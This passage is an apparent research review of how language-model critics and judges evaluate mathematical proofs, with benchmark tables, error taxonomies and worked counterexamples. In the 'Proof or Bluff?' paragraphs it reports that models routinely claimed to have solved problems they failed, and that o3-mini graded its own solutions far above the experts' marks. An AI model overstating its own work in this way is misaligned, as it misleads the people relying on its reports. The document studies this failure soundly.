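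The rule tests whether the omitted argument works and sets no limit on its length. A step that says "similarly" in place of two pages of computation would still pass if the computation came out right. A stricter rule would reject it because the solver never did the work. To check such claims, the annotators had the official solution, the internet, Python, Mathematica and language models, whereas the critics' prompt contained only the problem and the numbered steps. The annotators also spent an average of 90 minutes on each solution, and reviewers then spent another 63.

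Even with all that help, some flawed solutions were marked valid. Nie and colleagues re-examined the benchmark and changed five of the 42 solutions labelled valid to invalid, and a human expert confirmed the changes. Four of the five contained a false step. The other omitted the upper-bound half of its proof, which fills a page in the official solution.

Kong and colleagues' treatment of small omissions is harder to apply consistently. They class a "small omitted justification" as a recoverable error and write that such errors don't necessarily invalidate a proof. But their scoring counts a proof as correct only if it has no errors of either kind, so a critic that accepts a proof with one small omission gets zero for it. They also describe a critic as over-strict if it rejects a valid proof for omitting conventional intermediate steps, such as the routine derivation of a standard linear approximation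 used in a stability argument. A critic must therefore report some small omissions and ignore others, but the protocol doesn't define which. When annotators are unsure, they flag the case for discussion.

Other researchers avoid drawing a single line. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), who trained the proof-writing model DeepSeekMath-V2 at the Chinese company DeepSeek, use three marks. A fully correct solution with every step clearly shown earns 1, a generally correct one with omitted details or minor errors earns 0.5, and one with fatal errors or severe omissions earns 0. Small omissions therefore earn partial credit, though a grader still has to tell an omitted detail from a severe omission. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, a separate model called the calibrator receives the errors that the critic has flagged, along with a plain-language description of how strict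 to be. The user has to write this description, and can ask for every typo before publishing a paper but ignore typos at other times.

### Two example steps under each rule

The table applies the rules to the symmetry step and to the harmless "similarly" step about $x+1/x$. Its entries are interpretations of the written rules, not results from running the critics.

| Rule | "By symmetry the minimum is at $a=b=c$" | "Similarly, $x+1/x\le -2$ for negative $x$" |
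|---|---|---|
| Pandit and colleagues, critics' prompt read literally | Correct | Correct |
| Pandit and colleagues, annotators | Incorrect, as an unfounded leap | Correct, once the annotator has checked it |
| Huang and Yang | Critical error or justification gap, and a rejection either way | Justification gap, or an acceptably concise argument |
| Kong and colleagues, annotators | Fatal error | No error, or a recoverable error that makes the proof count as incorrect |
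| Nie and colleagues, error finder | Flag by the listed example, pass by the two questions if AM-GM counts as a repair | Pass |
| Nie and colleagues, Putnam policy | Substantial | Minor |
| Nie and colleagues, olympiad policy | Substantial, unless AM-GM counts as a routine detail | Minor |
| Nie and colleagues, First Proof policy | Substantial as an invalid inference, minor as an unexplained true claim | Minor |
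| Shao and colleagues, three marks | 0, or 0.5 on a generous reading | 1 or 0.5 |

The rules differ on both steps, and in several rows one rule allows two verdicts. Someone who knows only that a critic rejected a proof "for a gap" can't tell which standard the critic applied.

### Which reader, and how much work?

Nie and colleagues refer to a "competent reader" and a "competent grader" without saying what either knows. Huang and Yang ask the writer for enough detail that an expert can check the proof without filling gaps, and they ask the critic to grade like an IMO examiner. A step that is immediately clear to an expert may be all that an olympiad student is asked to prove.

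Kong and colleagues give the most concrete rule about what a reader will accept, but they give it to the prover. Provers may cite a result without proof if it is famous enough to have a Wikipedia page or similar. Citing a result from a paper earns an immediate zero if the result wouldn't appear in school or early undergraduate courses. The AM-GM inequality is safe under this rule, but 45 of the 245 problems in their proof-writing benchmark are at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, where a solver would naturally cite theorems well beyond those courses. Their critic's prompt omits the rule. It instructs the critic to accept a claim only if the proof justifies it adequately, and not to penalize a correct shortcut. A prover and a critic can therefore both follow their instructions and disagree about whether a citation is acceptable.

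A critic can also be given a different rule from the one used to label the solutions it is scored on. The First Proof referees failed ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 10, whose gaps one referee thought would take an expert days to fix. Under Nie and colleagues' First Proof policy, a gap of that size is minor as long as the stated route is coherent. This leniency suits their purpose, which is to avoid discarding rare valid solutions before an expert sees them. They applied the same policies to every method, so their comparison is fair, but the share of invalid solutions each method catches still depends on the policy.

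None of the written rules defines routine work by a measure such as hours or lines. Nie and colleagues come closest when they say that a reader should be able to fill the gap "without a new idea". They list repairs that go beyond routine, including a new lemma, a missing case, a check of a theorem's conditions and a nontrivial inequality. The list is useful because a critic can compare a repair with it. But whether an inequality is "nontrivial" depends on the reader, and checking a theorem's conditions can take anywhere from a few seconds to a week.

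### Does the critic have to try the repair?

Instructions differ on whether a checker should work out a missing step. Huang and Yang tell their critic to act as a verifier, not a solver, and forbid it to correct errors or fill gaps. Pandit and colleagues require their annotators to work out the step when a proof appeals to a "similar" argument, since nobody can confirm that an argument carries over without working through it at least roughly. Nie and colleagues fall in between. Their error finder has to judge whether a competent reader could fill the gap, and the surest way to find out is to try, but their validator must not excuse a real error by rewriting the solution into a better one.

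A critic that never tries to fill in a missing step has trouble telling a concise argument from a gap, and Huang and Yang say that theirs sometimes reports gaps that are "only slightly beyond trivial statements". A critic that does try may credit the solver with work the critic did. This is a particular risk for a strong model on an easy problem. It can use AM-GM to confirm the symmetry claim at once, so it may treat the missing proof as a detail. A stronger critic will also treat more gaps as routine, which makes it a poor stand-in for a student or an ordinary referee unless its prompt says whose ability to consider.

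A critic could try to repair the step and then check whether the result is still the solver's proof. The Putnam policy's condition about method suggests this test, as does Kong and colleagues' definition of a recoverable error, which requires the fix to leave the main strategy unchanged. For the "similarly" step, the repair is the earlier argument with $-x$ in place of $x$, so the proof is still the solver's. For the symmetry step, a repair that uses AM-GM gives a new proof. A repair that keeps the idea of symmetry needs several further steps, and a critic that writes them out will see that the solver supplied none of them.

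## How often do models write unjustified steps, and how often do critics accept them?

In early 2025, language models often left steps in their proofs unjustified. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested eleven reasoning models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), with four attempts at each problem. Four experts with olympiad backgrounds graded each solution out of 7, as in the competition. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the eleven averaged 2 or less. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed.

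For each failure, the experts recorded the first step that was wrong or inadequately explained. The most common class of failure was faulty logic, which covered fallacies and unjustified leaps. The models also tended to treat critical steps as trivial, and OpenAI's o3-mini frequently skipped such steps by labelling them "trivial". Other solutions checked a pattern in small cases and asserted that it held in general. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that Petrov and colleagues could not find anywhere.

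A leap can look small on the page. In one problem, Claude 3.7 had a polynomial with distinct roots and wanted to pick several of them, say $r$, $s$ and $t$, so that the product $(x-r)(x-s)(x-t)$ has no zero coefficient. It fixed all but the last root, noted that at least two candidates remained, and argued that they couldn't both make the same coefficient vanish. It concluded that one of them must leave every coefficient nonzero. But each candidate can spoil a different coefficient. If the fixed roots are 1 and 2 and the candidates are $-3$ and $-2/3$, the two products are

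$$x^3-7x+6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad x^3-\tfrac73x^2+\tfrac43,$$

and each has a zero coefficient. The roots 1, $-3$ and $-2/3$ do work, so a suitable choice exists even though the argument fails to find it.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, tested ten models on 200 proof problems, from junior high school to undergraduate level, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at just under 60%, and the average across all models was 29%. The judge could assign one or more of ten error types to a proof, and three of these, "vague argument", "hidden assumption" and "incomplete proof", are clearly kinds of unjustified step. Guo and colleagues concluded that the models could not be relied on to make each step correct and rigorous, often used premises that didn't exist, and often left proofs incomplete.

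Neither study counts unjustified steps separately. Petrov and colleagues grouped leaps with false inferences and recorded only the first fault in each solution. Guo and colleagues counted what a model judge flagged, and that judge was stricter than their human annotators. For example, it called a proof incomplete for using an unfamiliar theorem, even when the proof used the theorem correctly.

### What stronger provers leave out

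Olympiad scores rose quickly after that. MathArena, an evaluation platform run by several of the researchers behind *Proof or Bluff?*, reported a score of 95% on the 2026 USAMO, against 30% for the best model in the 2025 study. Models still struggle more with university mathematics. On the 245 proof problems that Kong and colleagues collected, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting scored 64.5% at undergraduate level and 48.9% at doctoral qualifying-exam level. It would have scored higher on a random sample of such problems, because Kong and colleagues had removed problems whose machine-written proofs a screening model consistently judged correct.

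Kong and colleagues also sorted the failed proofs by type of error. They define an unjustified logical leap as a nontrivial intermediate claim asserted without adequate proof, often with the word "clearly". Of GPT-5.5's 94 failures, 13 (14%) were leaps, 27 came from setting out to prove the wrong thing, for instance by declaring a true statement false, and 14 came from misreading the problem. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a much smaller open model, had 177 failures, of which 41 (23%) were leaps.

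Leaps and other ways of leaving out an argument, such as unjustified assumptions, misapplied theorems and incomplete arguments, account for 26 of GPT-5.5's failures and 68 of Intern's. Across 245 problems, that is roughly one proof in ten for GPT-5.5, the stronger model, and more than one in four for Intern.

Kong and colleagues found these failures using a critic model trained on expert annotations, so the counts depend on its accuracy. On 94 held-out proofs, the critic had a TNR of 85.0% and a TPR of 79.4%. Any leap it missed is not included in GPT-5.5's count of 13, and some of the proofs it failed may have been sound.

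Provers also write unjustified steps when they have most of a correct proof in front of them. To make training examples for a critic, *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) hid key steps in reference solutions and asked models to fill them in. The models often overlooked conditions or wrote unjustified transitions, in text that otherwise read like the official solution. Among the Putnam proofs that DeepSeek-R1 completed this way, 500 of 788 were invalid, compared with 194 of 563 when it wrote Putnam proofs from scratch. The researchers kept only proofs on which five model verdicts agreed, so these aren't failure rates over all attempts. Still, the model may have done worse at filling gaps because it had to connect two fixed passages and couldn't switch to an easier route.

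### How many invalid proofs critics accept

Early model graders scored proofs much higher than human experts did. Petrov and colleagues gave Claude 3.7, o3-mini and o4-mini the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of correct marking. On average, the human experts gave the eleven provers 4.6 points out of 42, while Claude 3.7 gave them 17.5, o3-mini 18.7 and o4-mini 9.4. In the most extreme case, o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points and the humans gave them 0.9. Claude 3.7 and o3-mini frequently gave points for incorrect or unjustified reasoning.

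In the most thorough test of critics that judge whole proofs, Kong and colleagues had eleven models (counting two settings of GPT-5.5 separately) judge the benchmark's 888 expert-annotated proofs. The table lists the critics in order of TNR, next to their own scores as provers. All figures are percentages.

| Critic | Own proofs, undergraduate | Own proofs, qualifying exam | TPR | TNR, verdict only | TNR, stricter score |
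|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high setting | 53.3 | 46.1 | 78.4 | 73.8 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 64.5 | 48.9 | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 40.0 | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5 | 28.9 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 51.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.0 | 26.7 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 50.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.0 | 33.5 | 91.5 | 55.2 | 43.0 |
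| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.5 | 17.8 | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 2.2 | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 27.0 | 16.7 | 95.2 | 38.7 | 30.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 40.0 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

Every critic accepted valid proofs more reliably than it rejected invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best prover on the undergraduate problems, yet it accepted 62% of the invalid proofs. GPT-5.5 accepted only about 27%, but it also rejected about 21% of the valid ones, mostly for harmless omissions and other minor issues. The verdict-only figures for gpt-oss-120b and Intern are identical to the decimal. In addition, gpt-oss-120b's TPR on the stricter score is 95.3, slightly higher than on the verdict alone, which shouldn't be possible. One of those rows may contain a copying error.

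Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which a screening model's repeated verdicts disagreed and dropped those that were trivial to judge. These rates therefore describe plausible, contested proofs, and critics would probably do better on a random sample. The set is also likely to be especially hard for Intern-S2-Preview-35B, one of the critics in the table, because it was the screening model.

Second, proofs with only recoverable faults count as invalid here, so some of the "missed flaws" are just notation slips or small omissions.

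The stricter score gives a critic 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0 depending on how well its report matches the expert's notes. The resulting TNR therefore includes partial credit and isn't the share of invalid proofs for which the critic found the right error. A critic that rejects an invalid proof but misses its first fatal error gets 0.5. A critic that finds the fatal error but overlooks lesser ones, or adds a few unfounded complaints, gets 0.75.

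Dividing the stricter TNR by the verdict-only TNR gives the average credit per rejection. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting averaged about 0.75. It could have reached that average by finding the main error nearly every time while making minor mistakes, or by being exactly right in half its rejections and missing the main error in the other half. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected few proofs but averaged about 0.92, which is possible only if it found the main error in roughly 85% or more of its rejections.

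### What the missed flaws consist of

Kong and colleagues classified the flaws that two of the critics missed:

| Flaw in the accepted proof | GPT-5.5, highest setting | Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified logical leap | 51 | 100 |
| Incomplete argument | 14 | 45 |
| Computational error | 15 | 32 |
| Misread problem | 11 | 33 |
| Wrong reference to an earlier step | 11 | 14 |
| False mathematical statement | 5 | 14 |
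| Other types | 5 | 13 |
| All missed flaws | 112 | 251 |

Leaps are the largest group of misses for both critics, at 46% for GPT-5.5 and 40% for Intern. Leaps and incomplete arguments together make up nearly three-fifths of each critic's misses. The table gives shares of misses rather than miss rates, so it can't show whether critics are especially bad at noticing leaps.

If 60% of the invalid proofs contained leaps, a critic that missed every type of flaw equally often would have leaps as 60% of its misses, so a share of 46% would mean that the critic was better than average at catching them. If only 20% of the invalid proofs contained leaps, the same 46% would mean that it was much worse than average. The miss rate for leaps is 51 divided by the number of invalid proofs with leaps, but Kong and colleagues don't report that number in their main results or appendix.

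The published figures put GPT-5.5's miss rate on leaps somewhere between 19% and 51%, assuming each proof has the same label in both columns. GPT-5.5 missed 112 invalid proofs, or 26.7% of them, so there were about 420 in total. Intern's figures give about 410. Intern missed 100 proofs with leaps and 151 with other flaws, so at least 100 of the invalid proofs contained leaps and at most about 270 did. GPT-5.5's overall miss rate of about 27% is within the range for leaps, so leaps could be easier or harder for it to catch than the average flaw.

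The two critics judged the same proofs, so the unknown number cancels out when we compare them. GPT-5.5, the stronger critic, missed 51% as many leaps as Intern did but only 40% as many flaws of all other kinds (61 against 151), so its advantage was smaller on leaps. The difference is modest for samples of this size and could be chance. GPT-5.5's advantage was also smaller on computational errors (15 missed against 32), so the pattern isn't limited to missing arguments.

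Kong and colleagues also infer from these categories that avoiding an error in one's own proof doesn't necessarily help in detecting it in someone else's. Reasoning errors, the group that includes leaps, made up 28% of GPT-5.5's failures as a prover but 66% of its misses as a critic. The inference may well be true, but these two percentages are weak evidence for it. GPT-5.5 judged proofs from various models, and if those models made many reasoning errors, such errors would make up most of its misses regardless of its skill as a critic.

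### Detection rates by type of error

Yang and colleagues sorted the 97 invalid proofs in their test set by type of error and measured how often a critic rejected each type, which Kong and colleagues do not report. They tested an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 before and after training it as a critic.

| Type of error | Invalid proofs | Rejected by the starting model | Rejected after training |
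|---|---|---|---|
| Misusing unjustified assumptions | 15 | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| Incomplete logic flow | 55 | 42.7% | 56.8% |
| Making up non-existent conclusions | 27 | 41.3% | 55.6% |

Each percentage is an average over eight runs per proof. The starting model missed incomplete logic, the type closest to a missing argument, more than half the time. But it missed invented results just as often, and its somewhat higher miss rate for assumptions rests on only 15 proofs. The table shows that a small critic accepts most flawed proofs of the most common type, but not that a missing argument is harder to catch than other errors. The model's overall accuracy of 71.6% implies that it accepted about 90% of the valid proofs.

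The three types aren't clean categories either. The researchers name them without giving formal definitions, and some of their examples of invented results are false statements as well as unsupported ones. In one, the prover had to work with positive $a,b,c,d$ satisfying $abcd=1$, and it cited a "known inequality" that in this case becomes

$$\frac ab+\frac bc+\frac cd+\frac da\ \ge\ a+b+c+d.$$

Taking $a=40$, $b=6$, $c=1/4$ and $d=1/60$ gives about 45.7 on the left and 46.3 on the right, so the inequality is false. A critic could have noticed this without testing numbers, because the problem begins by assuming the opposite inequality. Catching an invented claim like this doesn't require judging how much detail a reader needs.

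In another example, a critic accepted an incomplete argument. Two players take turns writing S or O on a row of 2,000 squares, and the first to complete SOS wins. The task is to prove that the second player can always win. The solution uses a trap, two S's with two empty squares between them, so that whoever writes in the gap lets the opponent complete SOS. In the solution, the second player looks for an existing S and makes a trap by placing another S three squares away. If she can't, she plays a safe move, which is always an O. According to the solution, she can eventually create a trap because the board has 2,000 squares.

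The theorem is true, but this strategy doesn't prove it. If the first player writes only O, no S appears, the second player keeps writing O, and the game is a draw. The starting model accepted the proof. It described the trap strategy as "not fully detailed" but judged the explanation sufficient. The trained critic rejected the proof and pointed out that the second player may not always be able to set a trap. It also wrongly stated that the solution never defined "trap", which is defined in the opening lines. Yang and colleagues' accuracy figures count only the verdict, so this rejection scores the same as one with a fully correct diagnosis.

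### Do better provers make better critics?

To test whether models that prove well also judge proofs well, Kong and colleagues used 31 qualifying-exam problems that appeared in both halves of their benchmark. They ranked the eleven models by how well they proved these problems and by how well they judged 91 proofs of them. They then compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. On the stricter score, proving skill had a correlation of 0.784 with TNR, $-0.492$ with TPR and 0.214 with balanced F1.

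Better provers rejected more of the invalid proofs, but they also tended to reject more of the valid ones, so their overall scores as critics were hardly better. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting was the best prover and rejected the largest share of invalid proofs on these problems, 63.7%, but it accepted only 53.3% of the valid ones. GLM-5.2 had the best balanced F1 and ranked seventh as a prover.

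The 0.784 correlation is tentative because it rests on only eleven data points, two of which are the same model at different settings. The two weakest provers also had the two lowest TNRs, and without them the correlation drops to about 0.60. Claude Opus 4.8 is the clearest exception, ranking third as a prover but seventh on TNR. The correlation also doesn't show whether proving skill itself improves TNR, since longer reasoning, for example, might help with both tasks.

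### Judges and experts on university coursework

*QEDBench* compares model judges with human graders on problems drawn mainly from textbooks and advanced exams. Five models attempted 272 problems in ten subjects, producing more than 1,300 proofs. Then 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading them, with two experts on each problem where possible and a third to settle disagreements. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1. It could pass with one small oversight, which may include some hand-waving over finer points, but a small mistake in a claim or calculation lowered the score to 0.75, which is a fail.

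The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Among the seven model judges, DeepSeek-V3 came closest, at 72.2%, followed by GPT-5.2 Pro at 74.1%, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. The first two look well calibrated, but a similar pass rate doesn't mean that a judge passed the same proofs. DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. Its errors in the two directions partly cancelled:

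$$0.677\times(1-0.123)+0.323\times0.396\approx 0.722.$$

GPT-5.2 Pro, the most discerning judge, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, a TNR of only about 62%. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. The failing proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro passed make up about 12% of all proofs and one in six of the proofs it passed.

The size and direction of the errors varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were on average 0.36 higher than the experts', and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 marked about 0.15 lower than the experts. The researchers think this is because experts accept implicit steps in standard contour integrals, whereas the models deduct marks when those steps are not written out. If so, these models misjudge which omissions are acceptable and which are genuine gaps, and making them uniformly stricter or more lenient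 would not fix this, because DeepSeek-V3 was too generous in some subjects and too harsh in others.

The benchmark also has examples of the unstated assumptions that experts penalised. In an algorithms problem about arbitrary graphs, provers assumed that the graph was finite so that their induction would end. In a graph theory problem about plane duals, they assumed the correspondence they were supposed to verify and ignored the requirement that the graph be connected.

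That requirement is easy to overlook because most graphs people draw are connected. The dual of a graph drawn in the plane has one vertex for each region of the drawing and one edge crossing each original edge. If the original graph is connected, each of its vertices corresponds to a region of the dual. This fails for two separate triangles. Together they have 6 vertices, 6 edges and 3 regions (the two insides and the outside), so the dual has 3 vertices and 6 edges. The dual is connected, so by Euler's formula it has $2-V+E=2-3+6=5$ regions, too few to match the 6 original vertices one-to-one. A proof that never mentions connectedness can still read smoothly, and every sentence in it can be true of the graphs the reader has in mind.

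The researchers also tested whether more explicit instructions would help. They had GPT-5.2 Pro grade with both the expert rubric and the benchmark's undergraduate rubric, which penalises the use of advanced theorems without derivation. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the experts' under the expert rubric and 0.67 under the undergraduate one, and the researchers concluded that the model largely ignores such instructions. That conclusion is reasonable, but the correlations can't measure how well the model followed the undergraduate rubric, because the experts graded only with the expert one. A judge that followed the undergraduate rubric perfectly should have moved away from their scores. Better evidence is that the provers' average scores fell only slightly under the undergraduate rubric, for example from 0.957 to 0.926 for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The experts, by contrast, often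 took off 0.5 or more when a proof hand-waved a core derivation, even though their rubric didn't contain the extra penalties.

Presentation also seems to have had a small effect on two of the judges. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave slightly higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting (correlations of 0.169 and 0.157), but GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

A critic can miss an omitted step even when asked specifically to check a proof for completeness. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, a model doing this check accepted ten solutions that had omitted a step. Those ten cases alone don't show how often this happens.

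MathArena addresses this by having three model judges grade each proof and keeping the lowest score. This makes sense if judges overlook faults more often than they invent them, as *QEDBench*'s figures suggest. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and its pass rate implies that it failed only about 9% of those they had passed. If three such judges made mistakes independently, all three would pass a flawed proof about 5% of the time. The real rate is probably higher, because judges are likely to overlook some of the same gaps.

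## What do critics miss when they check step by step?

When MathArena's judges mark down a proof, the score alone doesn't show where the fault is. A step-level critic judges each step separately, so a person or another model can go straight to a rejected step. Asking a critic to locate the fault is also a harder test, because a critic that rejects a proof for a bad reason will often point to the wrong step.

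Some faults don't belong to any one step. Suppose a solver writes the symmetry argument for $a+b+c\ge 3$ as three steps: "consider the case $a=b=c$", "since $abc=1$, all three equal 1 and the sum is 3", and "so the minimum is 3". The first step only picks a case, the second is a correct calculation, and the third is a true statement. The proof lacks an argument that no other case gives a smaller sum, but a critic that checks each step for a mistake could pass all three. Checking step by step can also cause false alarms. If a solver states a lemma in step 2 and proves it in step 6, a critic that requires immediate justification will reject a sound proof.

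### From three labels to a label on every step

Researchers first collected step labels on a large scale to train critics. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step* with PRM800K, about 800,000 labels on steps in model-written solutions to competition problems. Labellers marked steps positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. They used neutral for ambiguous steps, such as those that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. PRM800K had no label for a true claim without support. A labeller could mark such a step positive because the claim was right, or neutral because it looked doubtful. Anyone who used the data could then count neutral steps as good or bad.

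ProcessBench (Zheng et al., 2024) labels each solution with the position of its first wrong step. Under its guidelines, a missing justification was an error if the solution's validity depended on it. But if step 2 contains an arithmetic slip and step 5 asserts an unproved lemma, the label is 2, and the benchmark doesn't test whether a critic notices the lemma. Pandit and colleagues count only about 10% of ProcessBench as open-ended. The rest are problems whose answers a program can check, and on these a critic can do well by spotting wrong results.

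Newer benchmarks label every step. PRMBench has a model insert errors into correct solutions, and these may differ from the errors that provers make on their own. Hard2Verify uses solutions as the provers wrote them, and 78.5% of it is open-ended. This change in material greatly affects scores. When asked to name the first error, Llama-3.3-70B had a balanced F1 of 58.0 on ProcessBench and 2.5 on Hard2Verify, where it found the first error in only 2 of 158 flawed solutions.

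### Accepting and locating errors in Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from ten olympiads and other contests, including the Putnam, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them without tools. After removing badly formatted solutions, they had 200, with 1,080 correct and 780 incorrect steps. Only 42 solutions had no incorrect step. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 72 solutions, four of them fully correct.

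Steps that relied on an incorrect step also counted as incorrect, so flawed solutions averaged about five incorrect steps, and a single unproved lemma could account for all five. Whether a critic catches that lemma can therefore determine whether it gets credit on all five steps.

The table shows nine of the 29 critics. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published percentages and are based on the same set of step labels as the first two columns.

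| Critic | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps rejected | Flawed solutions rejected (of 158) | First faulty step located (of 158) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 148 | 107 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 143 | 81 |
| o3 | 95.1% | 62.3% | 120 | 72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.5% | 61.7% | 126 | 81 |
| o4-mini | 97.5% | 52.3% | 111 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 93 | 38 |
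| Seed-OSS-36B | 97.0% | 36.5% | 75 | 32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 32 | 10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 26 | 6 |

All nine critics accept most correct steps, so they differ mainly in how many incorrect ones they reject. The last two columns show how much a critic's verdicts alone can overstate its ability to find errors. GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but in 41 of those rejections it flagged the wrong step as the first faulty one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 62 of its 143 rejections. Some of these are probably near misses, since a missing argument can reasonably count against the step before or after it.

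Pandit and colleagues also asked the critics directly for the first wrong step, as ProcessBench does. Stronger critics mostly did better when they labelled every step, which the researchers think is because they then inspect each step more closely. That explanation doesn't seem to fit Gemini 2.5 Pro, which located 83 first errors when asked directly and 81 when it labelled every step. It improved because it raised fewer false alarms on the 42 sound solutions, 8 instead of 20. Seed-OSS-36B, a model from ByteDance, located fewer errors when it labelled every step, 32 instead of 48.

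Longer reasoning helped. The balanced F1 of gpt-oss-120b on individual steps rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. A majority vote over up to 16 low-effort runs of the smaller gpt-oss-20b barely changed its score, as one would expect if the runs tend to overlook the same steps.

Another finding by Pandit and colleagues, which they take as a sign that verifying tends to be easier than solving, is weaker than it looks. Each of the three provers also judged its own solutions, and on most problems it labelled a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. But a critic that accepted every step would label only the correct steps correctly, so its two shares would be equal. A larger share as a critic therefore means only that the model rejected more bad steps than good ones.

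Pandit and colleagues read Seed-OSS-36B's verdicts on several IMO-level problems and found that it repeatedly accepted partial or under-justified claims. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality held at one point and then treated it as an identity between polynomials. This inference is invalid because, for example, $x^2$ and $2x-1$ are both 1 at $x=1$ but are different polynomials. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the generalisation. In another solution, Claude Sonnet 4 invoked Weyl's equidistribution theorem, which concerns how evenly the fractional parts of an irrational number's multiples are spread, without giving the estimate it needed from the theorem or the integer $n$ it would use. Seed-OSS-36B accepted this step too, although the annotators objected to both omissions and to a missing case.

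Pandit and colleagues give only these two examples, without counts. A critic that accepts 63% of incorrect steps may also fail in ways that GPT-5 doesn't. We can't calculate a rate for unsupported leaps from the step labels, because the labels don't distinguish a leap from a false statement or from a step that only relies on an earlier error.

### A separate judge for logical gaps

Sheng and colleagues do isolate gaps. Their benchmark, IneqMath, has 200 test problems written by olympiad medallists. The solver must find either the best constant in an inequality or the relation between two expressions, so a program can check the answer while other judges examine the reasoning.

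The researchers first tried a single general judge, which had to check the answer and look for all four kinds of reasoning fault at once. Its verdicts agreed poorly with human labels on 80 solutions, so they dismissed it as unreliable. They then wrote separate instructions for each fault.

The logical-gap judge must flag unjustified non-obvious claims and skipped steps that lead to a conclusion. It accepts simple algebra and well-known results such as AM-GM without a derivation. A solver who mentions a numerical check has to show values, and one who appeals to an optimisation method has to show the main steps. In one example, the judge rejected the sentence "A numerical check confirms that the minimum occurs when $x=1$" because the solution contained no numbers. The judge has to ignore conclusions drawn from special cases, which another judge checks.

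With o4-mini in this role, the judge agreed with people on 77 of the 80 solutions. Its precision of 95.1% and recall of 97.5% imply that 40 solutions had a gap and that the judge accepted only one or two of them, a TNR of at least 95%.

This figure is probably optimistic, because Sheng and colleagues used the same 80 solutions to choose the model. They gave the same task to eight models. GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 64.6% of the solutions, o1 on 72.2%, o3-mini on 80.0% and o3 on 90.8%. Narrow instructions alone therefore don't make a good gap judge, and part of the advantage over the general judge may come from the choice of model.

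In one miss, the judge accepted a solution that set $y=z=1$ "without loss of generality" to bound $x(x-y)(z-x)$. The judge noted that the solution showed every derivative and checked every critical point, and it found no unsupported claim. It checked the work within that case but not whether setting $y=z=1$ was justified. The judge's instructions may have contributed, since they exclude special substitutions from its task.

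### Right answers with gaps

On average over the 24 models in the main results, all from 2025 or earlier, 85.0% of solutions failed the gap judge. This includes solutions with wrong answers. Sheng and colleagues don't report the share among right answers, but their other averages put it between 65% and 88%. The models gave the right answer in 43.0% of solutions, and only 15.0% of solutions passed the gap judge, so at least 28.0% of all solutions had a right answer and a gap. That is 65% of those with a right answer. The upper limit is 88% because 5.0% of solutions passed all five judges.

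The same calculation gives a range for each model:

| Prover | Right answer | Passed the gap judge | Passed all five judges | Right answers with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 19.5% | 6.0% | 73–92% |
| Grok 3 | 54.5% | 16.0% | 3.5% | 71–94% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 90–95% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 39.5% | 21.0% | 0–43% |
| Average of 24 models | 43.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 65–88% |

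A right answer from most of these models was poor evidence of a complete argument. It was much better evidence when it came from o3, even though o3 gave fewer right answers than the other three.

One of the right answers has such a gap. The task is to find the largest value of $abc+bcd+cde+dea+eab$ for positive numbers with $a+b+c+d+e=5$. The expression doesn't change if every letter moves one place along, and o4-mini concluded from this that all five numbers must be equal at the maximum. That gives 5, the correct answer. But the same reasoning fails for $ab+bc+cd+de+ea$, which has the same symmetry. Setting all five numbers to 1 gives 5 there too, but 2.4, 2.4, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 give about 6.13.

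A valid proof can still use the symmetry, but only to assume that $e$ is the smallest of the five numbers. The sum then equals $e(a+c)(b+d)+bc(a+d-e)$, and applying AM-GM to each part shows that it is at most

$$5-\frac{5}{108}\,t^2(9-t),\qquad\text{where } t=1-e.$$

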